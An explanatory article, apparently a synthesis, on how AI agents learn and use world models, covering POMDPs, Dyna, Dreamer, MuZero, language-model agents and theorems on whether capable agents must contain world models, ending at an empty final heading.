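# How AI agents learn and use models of the environments they act in

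## What is a world model, and what does an agent have to learn?

A world model is whatever an agent has that lets it predict the effects of its actions. A robot arm might predict where a cup will end up, and a language model that runs commands on a computer might predict what a web page will show after a click. Quanta Magazine compares such a model to a "computational snow globe", a miniature of the environment in which an AI system can try out a decision before acting on it. The idea predates modern machine learning. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traces it to psychologists' theories of mental models and to an early proposal by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. His design added a module, the "world model", to a controller, and this module learned to predict future inputs from earlier inputs and actions.

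Interest in world models has grown with foundation agents, systems that use a large pretrained model, usually a language model, to choose actions in an environment over many steps. Such an agent often starts in an environment that nobody has fully described to it, such as an unfamiliar code base or a game without instructions. It has to work out both the current state of the environment and what its actions would change. Much of the confusion about world models comes from failing to distinguish these two tasks.

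### The agent loop

An agent receives an observation, takes an action, and receives a new observation that depends partly on what it did. In a language-model agent, observations and actions are mostly text, and ordinary software called the harness passes them between the model and its environment. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, such as a command that prints a file. After a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message.

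The requests Bolin describes are stateless, so Codex sends the whole conversation again each time. The agent can therefore use what it has seen only if that information is in the prompt or somewhere it can look it up. The prompt has a maximum size, called the context window, which Codex can exhaust in a long task. Past a set threshold, Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter list of items. If that list omits something the agent did an hour ago, the agent may have no record of it.

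### States, observations and rules

The standard mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function and a reward function. The state is everything about the environment, visible or hidden, that affects what happens next. The transition function, P(s′ | s, a), also called the dynamics, gives the probability that the environment moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. The reward function gives the reward for taking each action in each state. "Markov" means that, given the present state and action, earlier states don't affect the probabilities of what comes next. If they do, the description of the state is missing something relevant.

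In a Markov decision process, the agent sees the state, but in practice it usually doesn't. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in an office building that may be almost sure it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, but unable to tell which. They add a set of observations to the Markov decision process, and a function that gives the probability of each observation after a given action and resulting state. This is called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. A coding agent works in a POMDP, because the state includes every file on the disk and every running process, but the agent observes only the text that its last command printed.

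The agent does have its history, the sequence of observations and actions so far. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) writes the history as hₜ = (o₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ) and defines a policy as a mapping from the history and the task to a probability for each possible action. For a language-model agent, the history is roughly the prompt.

### A lever and a door

A simple example is an environment with two rooms, one with a lever and the other with a closed door. The agent can walk to the other room, pull, push or wait. Pulling the lever permanently releases a latch on the door, but the lever springs back and the door looks the same as before. Pushing the door opens it if the latch is released and does nothing otherwise.

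The agent can receive only three observations: a room with a lever, a closed door, and an open door. There are more states than observations, because a closed door can be latched or unlatched. Pushing a closed door can therefore lead to different results, so a rule based only on the current observation can't reliably predict the next one. At best, it can give the frequency of each result. If the agent had pulled the lever before half of its pushes, the rule would give the door a 50% chance of opening, even though the door behaves deterministically.

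Acting on the current observation alone fails too. From the latched door, the shortest solution is to walk, pull, walk and push. But in the lever room the agent has to pull at one moment and walk at the next, and the room looks the same both times. An agent that always responds to the same observation with the same action will either pull forever or never pull. Kaelbling and colleagues note that adding randomness helps somewhat. An agent that tosses a fair coin between pulling and walking in the lever room, and between pushing and walking at the door, gets through after 12 actions on average instead of four. An agent that knows the rule and the starting position needs to remember only whether it has pulled the lever yet.

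Sometimes the agent cannot be sure of that fact, say because somebody else may have been at the lever. Then it can keep a belief state, a probability for each possible state. After action a and observation o, the new belief in a state s′ is

b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′, a) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s).

The sum on the right carries the old beliefs forward through the transition function, and the first factor reweights them by how probable each state makes the agent's observation. Suppose the door also sticks, so that a push on the unlatched door works only nine times in ten, and the agent starts out believing there is a 50% chance that the latch is free. It pushes and nothing happens. The probability of that is 0.1 if the latch is free and 1 if it isn't, so the agent's belief that the latch is free falls to 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that a properly computed belief state contains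 all the information the history provides about the current state. But an agent needs the transition function to compute it, so an agent that doesn't know how the door works can't do so.

That is the harder case, and the usual one for an agent in a new environment. Zhu observes that past transitions would still be useful even if the latch were visible, because they help to identify the dynamics. Suppose a newcomer pushes the ordinary door, which does not stick, and fails to open it. The newcomer then wanders into the other room, pulls the lever, comes back, pushes again and gets through. The lever is one of several possible explanations. The table gives the result of the last push in three runs, each starting at the door with everything reset.

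| Possible rule | Push, walk, pull, walk, push | Push, walk, wait, walk, push | Walk, pull, walk, push |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lever releases the door | opens | stays shut | opens |
| The door opens on the second push | opens | opens | stays shut |
| The door opens for anyone who has left and come back | opens | opens | opens |
| The door opens from the fifth action onwards | opens | opens | stays shut |
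| The lever works, but only after a failed push | opens | stays shut | stays shut |

The first run, which solved the task, does not distinguish between these rules. The second run repeats it with a wait in place of the pull, and the third repeats it without the initial push. Only the lever rule predicts that the door will be open, shut and open at the end of the three runs. A door that opened at random on half of all pushes would produce the same five push results once in 32 attempts, so a careful agent would repeat the runs. If the environment cannot be reset, the agent has to try the run without the lever first, because nothing relatches the door. Kaelbling and colleagues stress that a POMDP has no separate class of actions for gathering information; a push, for example, may open the door and is also a test.

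### Where the knowledge can reside

One place an agent can store the rule, or the part of it that it has learned, is its network's weights, the numbers that training sets. Text on the internet is full of actions and their consequences, and Zhu argues that a language model trained to predict such text may pick up some knowledge of dynamics without being trained specifically for that. Such weights could supply a good first guess, such as that a lever near a stuck door is worth pulling, but not whether this particular door opens on the second push. Researchers disagree about how deep the knowledge goes. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* contrasts the view of Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that such networks learn a "compressed, abstract, usable representation" of the world with the view that they mostly retrieve approximate matches from memorised training data. *Agentic Cognitive Depth*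 (2026) rates the factual knowledge in current agents' weights as partly unreliable and their causal models as largely absent.

An agent can also hold knowledge of its environment in the context of the current task. A language model with frozen weights can read a transcript in which a push failed, a pull followed and a second push worked, and its activations, the intermediate values it computes while reading, can reflect the rule. This knowledge lasts as long as the transcript does. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that predict text environments, treats this as a separate method of building a world model, in which the developer turns a frozen model into one by choosing what goes into its input.

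An agent can also write the rule down in a file or a memory store, as "pull the lever before pushing the door". The note survives when the harness shortens the record, and a person can read and correct it. But Li and colleagues observe that free-form language, though easy for a language model to produce and use, does little to enforce consistency or completeness. For example, the note about the lever leaves it unclear whether the agent must pull it only once or every time.

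Finally, the agent can write a program:

```
def step(room, released, action):
    if action == "walk":
        room = "door" if room == "lever" else "lever"
    if action == "pull" and room == "lever":
        released = True
    opened = action == "push" and room == "door" and released
    return room, released, opened
```

This is the example's full transition function up to the moment the door opens. The agent can run it forward through a series of imagined actions, which researchers call a rollout, and can compare its output with every recorded step. In Li and colleagues' description, the language model is the author of the world model, which consists of the code and whatever executes it.

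An agent may use all four at once. Its weights can suggest the lever, its transcript can confirm it, and a note or program can preserve it. A world model is implicit if the predictive knowledge exists only in weights or activations, and explicit if it is a separate component that the agent can run, such as a program or a second network.

### Two senses of "world model"

An agent can know that the latch is free without knowing that levers free latches, and the reverse is also possible. It might remember pulling the lever without knowing that this matters, or understand the mechanism but forget whether it has pulled the lever yet. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) formally draws the same distinction between state estimation, which infers the present state from past observations, and state transition, which predicts the next state from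 the present one and an action. The paper adds that many recent systems skip state estimation by treating the entire observation history as the state. A language-model agent that keeps its full transcript does much the same.

Authors use "world model" for a representation of the environment's state, a way to predict how that state changes, or both. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) use it for a representation of the state, such as a robot vacuum cleaner's position on a floor plan, and explicitly leave the effects of actions to future work. Zidan and colleagues find that in model-based reinforcement learning the term often means a learned transition function together with a predictor of reward. Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018), which popularised the phrase in deep learning, covers both state and prediction. In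 their account, an agent benefits from a representation of the present and past and from a way to predict what comes next.

Other definitions differ in scope. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reserves the term for the state transitions of the physical world and requires a world model to handle every kind of sensory data, which would exclude a model of a website or a text game. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* defines the term more broadly, to cover everything an agent maintains about its task and surroundings, including a model of its own abilities. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) says that the term lacks a precise definition. As a result, according to Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Agentic World Modeling*, papers report strong progress under one meaning that nobody can compare with results under another.

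From here on, "world model" means anything in or available to an agent that can be used to predict the consequences of its actions. This is the dynamics sense of the term, and it applies to websites and text games as well as physical settings such as kitchens. Knowledge of the present state alone is not a world model, although predictions start from it.

The words "of its actions" matter because Zhu separates models that take the agent's next action as an input from models that only forecast what tends to come next, as many video predictors do. Suppose a model that only forecasts were trained on recordings of residents who always pull the lever first. It would learn that people who walk up to the door go through it, but a visitor could not use it to decide whether to pull the lever.

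### Prediction, goals and choice

For an agent that interacts through text, the natural test of a world model is whether it predicts the next observation. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) defines a language world model as a text generator that takes the history and the current action and outputs what the environment would return, such as the contents of a file after a tool call or a page of results after a web search. The model doesn't have to name the hidden state, but it has to use the earlier pull to predict the door correctly.

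An agent can predict its environment well without knowing what goal to pursue. If someone asks it to keep the door shut, its predictions stay the same but the right actions change. Chu and colleagues therefore place reward and policy outside the world model, as components that use its predictions. Their example is a weather emulator, which can simulate the atmosphere for days ahead without a planner. In an unfamiliar game, the agent may not know the goal at first, and it may fully understand how the door works before it learns that the goal is to get through it.

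Nor do a correct model and a known goal settle the choice of action. With four possible actions per step there are 256 sequences of four steps and about 1.1 trillion of twenty. The model can say where any one of them leads, but something else has to decide which ones to examine. Zhu expresses the separation as a product. The probability that an agent with goal g takes action a and then sees observation o is

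π(a | h, g) × P(o | h, a),

where π is the policy and the second factor is the prediction. A language model trained on complete transcripts of agents at work can learn both factors through the same next-word objective, and may still be much better at one than the other. An agent that has memorised "walk, pull, walk, push" opens the door every time with no grasp of why, at least until someone moves the lever. Whether an agent could reach a wide range of goals that way, without any world model, is a mathematical question of its own.

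High predictive accuracy can mislead for a related reason. Suppose an agent has a log of 1,000 pushes on the door, and the door opened only on the ten that came after a pull. The prediction "stays shut" is right 99% of the time, but an agent that trusted it would never get through. Zhu makes the general point that a model can predict observations accurately and still miss the part of the environment that matters for action, and that a compact model that keeps this part can support good decisions without reproducing the rest. A model that is wrong about the colour of the walls but right about the latch is good enough for this door. Errors also matter more in situations the agent reaches.

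## How does this differ from model-based reinforcement learning?

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. As Zhu explains, a model-free method adjusts either the policy or estimates of the reward that actions lead to, directly from experience. A model-based method also learns an explicit world model, a table or network that predicts the environment, and uses the predictions to choose or improve actions.

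The procedure starts with collecting transitions. The agent acts and records each observation, action, reward and next observation. A learning algorithm then fits a model to the record. In the standard objective that Zhu gives, it looks for the parameters θ that maximise

Σ log p_θ(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ),

the total log-probability that the model gives to the observations that actually followed. A similar predictor estimates the reward.

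The agent can then use the model to plan as it acts. It rolls out many candidate action sequences, takes the first action of the best one, and plans again from the next observation. Alternatively, it can train a policy on rollouts beforehand, treating them as experience, and then act without looking ahead. Both methods depend on the model being right about situations that the recorded data may not cover, so many systems collect more transitions once the policy has improved.

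### Dyna

Dyna is an early and simple system of this kind. Richard Sutton described it in *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* (1991). After each real action, the agent updates its model, then draws hypothetical transitions from the model and learns from them with the same rule it applies to real ones.

In the version called Dyna-Q, the agent keeps a number Q(s, a) for every state and action. This is its estimate of the reward that will follow, with later rewards counting for less. When action a in state s brings reward r and leads to state s′, the update, from Sutton, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, is

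Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + β [r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where β is the learning rate and γ the discount. The model itself is just a table of what followed each action, so fitting it means filling in an entry.

A simple example is a chain of three states, A, B and a goal. The only action moves the agent forward, and reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. The discount γ is 0.9, and all estimates start at zero. The learning rate is 1, so each update replaces the old estimate with r + γ max Q.

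| Event | New estimate | Q(A) | Q(B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real step from A to B | 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Real step from B to the goal | 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Replay of A to B in the model | 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |

The agent takes no real step in the last row. Without a model, it would have to go back to A and walk to B again before it learned that A is worth anything, and a longer chain would take one more pass for each extra state.

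Sutton found the same pattern in a maze of 54 cells. Without planning, the agent learned only one more step of the route on each trip to the goal. When it planned with 100 hypothetical steps for every real one, it had generally found the shortest route by its fourth trip.

A learned model can also go out of date. When Sutton opened a shortcut in a maze the agent had already learned, plain Dyna-Q never found it, because its model still had a barrier there and nothing prompted it to check. Sutton fixed this by adding a bonus of ε√n to the reward, where n is the number of steps since the agent last tried that action in that state and ε is a small constant. The agent with the bonus found the shortcut, but it earned slightly less reward while the maze stayed the same because it spent time rechecking.

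### From tables to networks

A table is no use for a video game, where almost every screen is new. In 2018, Ha and Schmidhuber used neural networks instead. One network compressed each frame into a short vector. Its loss measured how badly a decoder rebuilt the frame from that vector, plus a term that kept the vectors close to a standard normal distribution. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, predicted a probability distribution for the next vector, given the current one and the action. Its loss was the negative log-probability of the vector that came next. An evolutionary algorithm tuned a small controller to earn reward.

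The survey *Sensor-Driven World Models for Embodied Intelligence* credits Ha and Schmidhuber with showing that an agent can train entirely inside a learned "dream" and then use its policy outside it. In their experiment, they used the policy in the original video game. They also ran into a lasting problem with this approach. The controller learned to move in ways that stopped the simulated monsters from ever shooting, but these movements didn't work in the real game. Making the predictions more random reduced the problem.

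The Dreamer systems train the parts of the world model together. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, describe the third generation, DreamerV3. An encoder turns each image into a code, and a recurrent network keeps a memory of earlier codes and actions. From the memory, the model predicts the next code. From the memory and code together, it predicts the reward, whether the episode continues, and the image itself. The loss is

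L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 L_rep.

L_pred is the negative log-probability of the actual image, reward and continuation. The other two terms measure the gap between the code predicted from memory and the code the encoder produces from the image. L_dyn adjusts the predictor to close the gap, and L_rep adjusts the encoder so that its codes are easier to predict. An encoder that gave every image the same code would eliminate the gap but be useless. L_pred penalizes this, and the other two terms stop affecting training once the gap is small.

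DreamerV3 learns its behaviour from 16-step rollouts made of codes rather than images. One network, the actor, chooses the actions, and another, the critic, estimates the reward still to come after the rollout ends. In the real environment, the actor picks actions without lookahead. DreamerV3 learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings. In Minecraft, it learned from scratch, without human examples, and found a diamond within 100 million steps in all ten training runs. Those steps would fill almost 2,800 episodes of the maximum length, and the researchers had made the game easier by speeding up block-breaking and providing ready-made crafting actions.

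Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, did away with the interaction. Their Dreamer 4 learned from a fixed set of 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play, in three phases:

1. A network learns to compress video frames, and a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) learns to predict the compressed frames from earlier frames and actions. The researchers add noise to the frames, and the main loss is the squared error between the network's estimate and the clean version. A further term trains the network to do the work of two small denoising steps in one, so that it can generate a frame in four passes.
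2. The same transformer learns to imitate the recorded players' actions and to predict rewards on 20 tasks.
3. The researchers freeze the transformer and improve the policy by reinforcement learning on its rollouts.

Using raw mouse and keyboard actions, Dreamer 4 found diamonds in only about seven of 1,000 hour-long test episodes (0.7%), but no earlier agent that learned only from recordings had found any.

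### MuZero and value equivalence

MuZero, which DeepMind published in 2020, plans without predicting observations. One network turns recent observations into a hidden state. A second takes a hidden state and an action, and returns a reward and the next hidden state. A third takes a hidden state and returns a value, meaning the expected future reward, and a probability for each action. MuZero chooses a move by using these networks to search a tree of possible futures.

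For training, the model starts from a recorded position and runs forward through the actions the agent actually took. Leaving out a standard penalty on large weights, the loss is

L = Σₖ [ℓʳ(uₖ, rₖ) + ℓᵛ(zₖ, vₖ) + ℓᵖ(πₖ, pₖ)].

At each step k, MuZero's training loss compares the predicted reward rₖ with the actual reward uₖ, the predicted value vₖ with the return zₖ that followed (in a board game, the final result), and the predicted action probabilities pₖ with the proportions πₖ in which the tree search tried each action. The loss has no term that compares the model's hidden state with the actual screen or board.

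MuZero can leave out observations because its search never uses them. The search adds up rewards and values, so a model that gets those right leads to the same choices as a perfect simulator. The general idea is value equivalence. A model is value equivalent to an environment, for a given set of policies and value functions, if both give the same result for

E[r + γ v(s′)]

in every state, for every policy and every value function v in the set.

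Suppose the only reward in the lever-and-door environment is for opening the door, and somebody keeps repainting the walls. A model that predicts observations has to predict the paint. A value-equivalent model needs only four states until the door opens, because the agent is in one of two rooms and the latch is either free or not. It has to track the latch because pushing the door earns the reward only when the latch is free.

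A model that leaves out paint colour lacks information the agent needs if the goal changes to finding a blue room. Rewards alone can also give a model very little to learn from. An agent that has never opened the door has seen only zero rewards, and a model that treats every situation as the same state predicts those perfectly. Reconstructing observations gives the model something to learn from even then, but as *MuDreamer* (2024) explains, it forces all the information in an observation, including the paint colour, through the model's hidden state.

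The evidence doesn't settle which approach is better. Hafner and colleagues blocked different training signals in DreamerV3 on 14 tasks and found that its performance depended mostly on reconstruction and much less on predicting reward and value. DreamerV3 also beat MuZero on a standard set of 57 Atari games with a fraction of the computing power, but the two systems differ in many other ways. The MuDreamer paper proposes a version of Dreamer without reconstruction. Zhu describes other methods that predict future codes without reconstructing the image and use a separate penalty to stop all the codes from becoming the same.

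### How language-model agents compare

Unlike Dreamer or MuZero, a language-model agent need not have any component whose job is to predict the environment.

| | Explicit model-based reinforcement learning | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective | Predict observations or codes, rewards and sometimes values in the target environment | Predict the next piece of text, then usually earn reward on tasks |
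| Location of the dynamics | A table or network that can run separately | Weights and context, sometimes notes or a program |
| Interaction needed in a new environment | From hours of play to hundreds of millions of frames, or a large set of recordings | Often only what happens during one task |
| Prior knowledge | Usually none | Text and code about many environments |
| Means of planning | Search, or a policy trained on rollouts | Reasoning in text, sometimes with a separate simulator |
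| Ease of inspection | Anyone can run the model and check its predictions, though hidden states may be unreadable | Written reasoning is readable, but knowledge in the weights is not |

The training objectives are more similar than they seem, because a language model trained on transcripts of agents at work also learns to predict observations. But the transcripts usually include the goal, which can distort the predictions. If most transcripts end in success, the model can learn that whatever an agent tries tends to work. To guard against this in Dreamer 4, Hafner and colleagues kept information about the task away from the part that predicts the next frame, and trained that part on ordinary stretches of play rather than on selected successes. Ordinary training on text has neither safeguard. The reinforcement learning that follows is usually model-free, so it rewards good actions but has no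 loss for predicting observations, although some developers add one.

Prior knowledge lets a language-model agent manage with so little interaction, but how much of it an agent has is hard to measure. For example, Voyager, a language-model agent, plays Minecraft without DreamerV3's 100 million steps of practice. As the DreamerV3 paper notes, though, Voyager calls high-level commands from a scripting layer that people built for the game, so it never has to learn to aim or walk.

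In the Dreamer 4 experiments, researchers also trained a policy that started from Gemma 3, a general model of text and images, on the same Minecraft recordings. It made an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes, compared with 29% for Dreamer 4. Dreamer 4's network was a better starting point even when the policy only imitated the recordings and had not yet practiced on rollouts. Gemma 3 had far more general training, but Dreamer 4's network had learned to predict all of the recorded play, while the Gemma policy trained only on the parts relevant to the tasks. For controlling a game by mouse and keyboard, knowing how that game responds seems to help more than broad knowledge. The result is weak evidence about tasks that consist of text.

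Dreamer 4 can also learn mostly from passive data, much as a language model does. Hafner and colleagues trained it on all the video but only 100 hours of the matching actions. This gave 85% of the benefit of having all the actions on one measure of image accuracy, and the full benefit on another.

One advantage of planning in text over frame-by-frame rollouts is that a single sentence, such as "install the package, then run the tests", can cover dozens of actions. But the predictions behind that sentence may be wrong. Zhu warns that ordinary language training does not ensure reliable predictions over long horizons or for unfamiliar actions.

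An explicit model is easier to test on its own. In one test of Dreamer 4, a person played inside the model's predictions and tried 16 tasks, such as building a wall. The player completed 14, compared with five in the best earlier Minecraft model, which filled in large structures that the player had never built. But Dreamer 4 keeps only 9.6 seconds of context, and items in the inventory sometimes changed by themselves during the test. A tester can ask a language-model agent what an action will do, but the answer may not reflect whatever knowledge guides the agent's choices.

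### Between the two

Some explicit world models get part of their knowledge of the dynamics from their input, as a language model does from its prompt. In *Scaling to Adapt*, Yan, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models on grid worlds with hidden rules that change how a command moves the agent, for instance by rotating its direction. The model receives a set of recorded transitions, each with an image, an action and the next image, and predicts a code for the result of a new action under the same rules. Its loss is the squared error in that code, plus a penalty that stops the codes from all becoming the same.

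The researchers trained the models on single rules, then froze the weights and tested them on pairs of rules that had not appeared together in training. Predictions of the next state were correct 31.6% of the time when the input included no transitions, and 69.3% of the time when it included 256 transitions from random actions.

In separate tests, Yan and colleagues varied the transitions to see what the model was using. Transitions from a different map with the same rules helped just as much as ones from the same map. Transitions from the same map with the wrong rules lowered accuracy to 22.0%, compared with 31.8% with no transitions. Mixing up which action went with which result removed most or all of the benefit. The model was therefore using the link between actions and results rather than recognising the scene.

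This ability comes from training. With the smallest training budget, accuracy was 30.5% with or without the 256 transitions. With the largest, it was 69.1% with them and 34.6% without. But the transitions helped the agent reach a goal most at a middling budget, where they raised its success rate by as much as 45.9 percentage points. At the largest budget, they raised it by only 26.6 points, even though the training loss was lower. Errors in the predicted codes for the unseen pairs had started to rise there, which suggests that the larger models had fitted the single rules too closely.

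Other world models take a description of the rules as input. *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions* (Nguyen and Lee, 2025) builds one on DreamerV3 for a game in which the agent must collect a message and deliver it while avoiding an enemy. A short manual identifies, for example, the ferry chasing the agent as the enemy. The model matches each sentence to a figure on the grid by the figure's name and movement. It has no decoder for rebuilding observations. The policy trains on the model's rollouts.

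The agent won 96.6% of games when the figures moved in the same combination of ways as in training. When it had trained on one combination and was tested on others, it won 51.6%, while a model-free method designed to resist misleading patterns in the training data won 76%. An agent using Dynalang, an earlier world model that reads text but has no explicit step for matching sentences to figures, won almost no games.

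Nguyen and Lee also let the agent practise on a new game before playing it, using rollouts the model generated from the manual and the opening position. This applies Dyna's idea to an environment where the agent has not yet acted. In the hardest setting, the average score rose only from −0.11 to −0.01, and results after practice varied by about 0.12 between training runs.

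## Must a capable agent contain a world model?

Researchers have long disputed whether an agent could reach a wide range of goals with memorised actions and no world model. In 1970 two cyberneticians published a proof that successful control requires a model, and in 1991 a roboticist used working machines to argue that intelligence can largely do without one. Theorems published since 2024 show that an idealised agent that is good enough at a wide range of long tasks must carry accurate information about its environment's dynamics. They do not establish whether the agent uses this information as a model, and language-model agents do not meet the theorems' conditions.

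### The good regulator theorem

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) considers a regulator that responds to a system to keep some outcome steady, as a thermostat does with temperature. The outcome Z depends on the system's state S and the regulator's response R. A regulator is optimal if it minimizes the entropy of Z, which is low when the outcomes vary little. The paper's theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same system state, so R = h(S) for some function h.

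To see why, suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes gives a response leading to one outcome and sometimes a response leading to another. Shifting probability towards whichever outcome is already more common overall would lower the entropy, so the regulator is not optimal. An optimal regulator's responses in a given state must therefore all lead to the same outcome, so it can use just one of them without raising the entropy.

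Conant and Ashby called such a regulator a model of the system, and concluded that the brain must learn by forming models of its environment. The proof doesn't support this conclusion. The function h gives a response for each state and predicts nothing. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that h can even be constant. A regulator that does the same thing in every state can therefore count as a model. Wentworth (2021) adds in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that the proof lets the regulator see the system's state directly, so it doesn't have to reconstruct anything. Low entropy also doesn't mean a good outcome. A broken heater that holds a room at exactly 40 °C achieves the lowest entropy possible. Conant and Ashby conceded that some equally successful regulators are not models, but dismissed these as unnecessarily complex.

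Wentworth repaired the theorem by changing the task. In his version, the agent sees some data, stores a summary, and only later learns what it has to do. The summary must then be equivalent to a full set of probabilities for the system's possible states, given the data. This holds if the agent acts optimally, the summary contains no more information than it needs, and the possible tasks are varied enough that any difference in these probabilities would change the best action in at least one of them. Because the agent doesn't know which task is coming, it must keep everything relevant. But the summary is a belief state, which includes the system's dynamics only if the agent is unsure of them.

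### Acting without representations

*Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) describes mobile robots that worked unsupervised in ordinary offices. Brooks built them from parallel parts that each connected perception directly to action, instead of from modules that pass representations to one another. Richens and colleagues summarise his position as the view that the world is its own best model. A robot that can look at its surroundings again has less need to remember or predict them. Brooks later noted that critics often took him to reject representation altogether (quoted in Jordanous, 2020, *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*).

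Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, try to reconcile agents of this kind with the good regulator idea. They count an agent as a good regulator if, from at least one starting point, it and its environment stay within a chosen set of good states for ever. They prove that an observer can then interpret each of the agent's internal states as a belief about which environment states are possible, and that these beliefs update consistently as the agent receives sensory input. The beliefs may be trivial, so having a model in this sense implies very little about what an agent can predict. For example, if the environment stays in the good set whatever the agent does, the belief can simply be that the environment is somewhere in that set.

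### The theorem of Richens and colleagues

Richens and colleagues make stronger assumptions about the agent and reach a stronger conclusion. They define a world model as an approximation of the transition function, the dynamics sense of the term, and prove that anyone who can question a sufficiently capable agent about its choices can work out such a model.

The environment in their theorem has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent sees the full state, the transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions. The lever-and-door environment does not meet two of these conditions, because the latch is hidden and, once released, never closes again.

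The agent is a deterministic policy that takes a history and a goal and returns an action. The simplest goals are to be in a certain state, or to take a certain action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. A sequential goal is several of these to be met in order, and a composite goal is met by completing any one of a set of sequences. The depth n of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. An agent has failure rate δ if, for every goal of depth up to n, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest achievable. If the best possible agent would reach some goal 60% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 has to reach it at least 54% of the time.

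The proof relies on either-or goals. For example, an agent might face a door that opens on 70% of pushes and swings shut after every attempt. Beside it are a red button and a green button that do nothing. The agent's goal is *either* to press red and then push the door ten times with at most k openings, *or* to press green and then push it ten times with more than k openings. Once it has pressed a button, the agent can only push the door, so its only real decision is which button to press. A good agent presses the one with the better odds.

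| k | Chance of at most k openings (red) | Chance of more than k openings (green) | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | green |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | green |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | red |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | red |

An optimal agent switches from green to red at k = 7, so the estimate of the door's probability is 7/10. This estimate requires only knowing which button the agent would press for each k, without looking inside the agent or letting it touch the door. Repeating the questions for every combination of state, action and next state gives the whole transition function.

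A worse agent gives a blurrier answer. With δ = 0.5, it may press the wrong button whenever that button has at least half the chance of the right one. It could then switch at 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate would be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8. More pushes sharpen the estimate again, because the proportion of openings varies less over a long series. Richens and colleagues prove that for a transition with true probability P the error is at most

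√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

When n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the goal has room for 50 pushes, since each push uses two steps and the button uses one. For P = 0.5 the bound is √(0.5/90), or about 0.075, so an agent this good must in effect encode the probability as a value between roughly 0.42 and 0.58. A poor agent must also encode it accurately if its goals are long enough. With δ = 0.9, an agent that handles goals of depth 2,001 must encode the same probability to within 0.05. If an action always or never has a given result, the bound is zero, so the questions recover that fact exactly from any agent with δ below 1.

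For P = 0.01, however, the bound is about 0.015, which is more than the probability itself. The door example shows why. If the door opens on one push in a hundred, there is a 61% chance that it won't open at all in 50 pushes. An agent that thought the door could never open would press the same buttons as one that knew the true probability. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with limited horizons or imperfect success need only learn the more common transitions. This is a gap for anyone relying on the theorem, because rare results can be the ones that matter most, such as a command that wipes a disk one time in a hundred.

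The theorem also does not apply to agents that care only about the next step, which Richens and colleagues call myopic. They prove that the choices of even a perfect myopic agent reveal nothing about the size of any transition probability. Suppose the agent has to open a door in one step and chooses to push rather than kick. Pushing might work 90% of the time and kicking 20%, or both might work half the time, or hardly ever. The agent only needs to know how the actions rank. The sizes of the probabilities start to matter when it has to compare one series of events with another.

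### Extracting the model

Richens and colleagues tested the extraction on randomly generated environments with 20 states and five actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible results. They used a simpler set of either-or goals, in which the agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures. For the door that opens 70% of the time, the probability of ten openings in a row is 0.028, compared with 0.09 for two failures in a row and 0.027 for three. If an agent prefers two failures to ten openings, but ten openings to three failures, the extraction estimates the door's probability of opening at about 0.72.

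The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps. Longer goals reduced the average error in the recovered probabilities more when the agents had more training. After 500 steps, raising the goal depth from 10 to 600 only reduced the error from 0.171 to 0.155. After 10,000 steps, the error fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.031 at depth 200 and above. That is about as low as it could be, because 10,000 steps amount to roughly 100 tries of each action in each state. Estimating the probabilities from 100 tries would leave an average error of about 0.03 if five results were equally likely.

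All the agents failed completely on some goals, so strictly δ = 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing. The average error was still smaller for agents that could handle deeper goals, and it shrank at about the rate the bound would suggest. In this small environment, good average performance was enough to produce that trend.

But each agent was designed to build an explicit model from its random steps and plan with it. The algorithm then recovered this model from the agent's choices. The experiment shows that the extraction works, but it isn't evidence that an agent without an explicit model acquires an implicit one, a claim that only the theorem supports.

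### Random choices and hidden states

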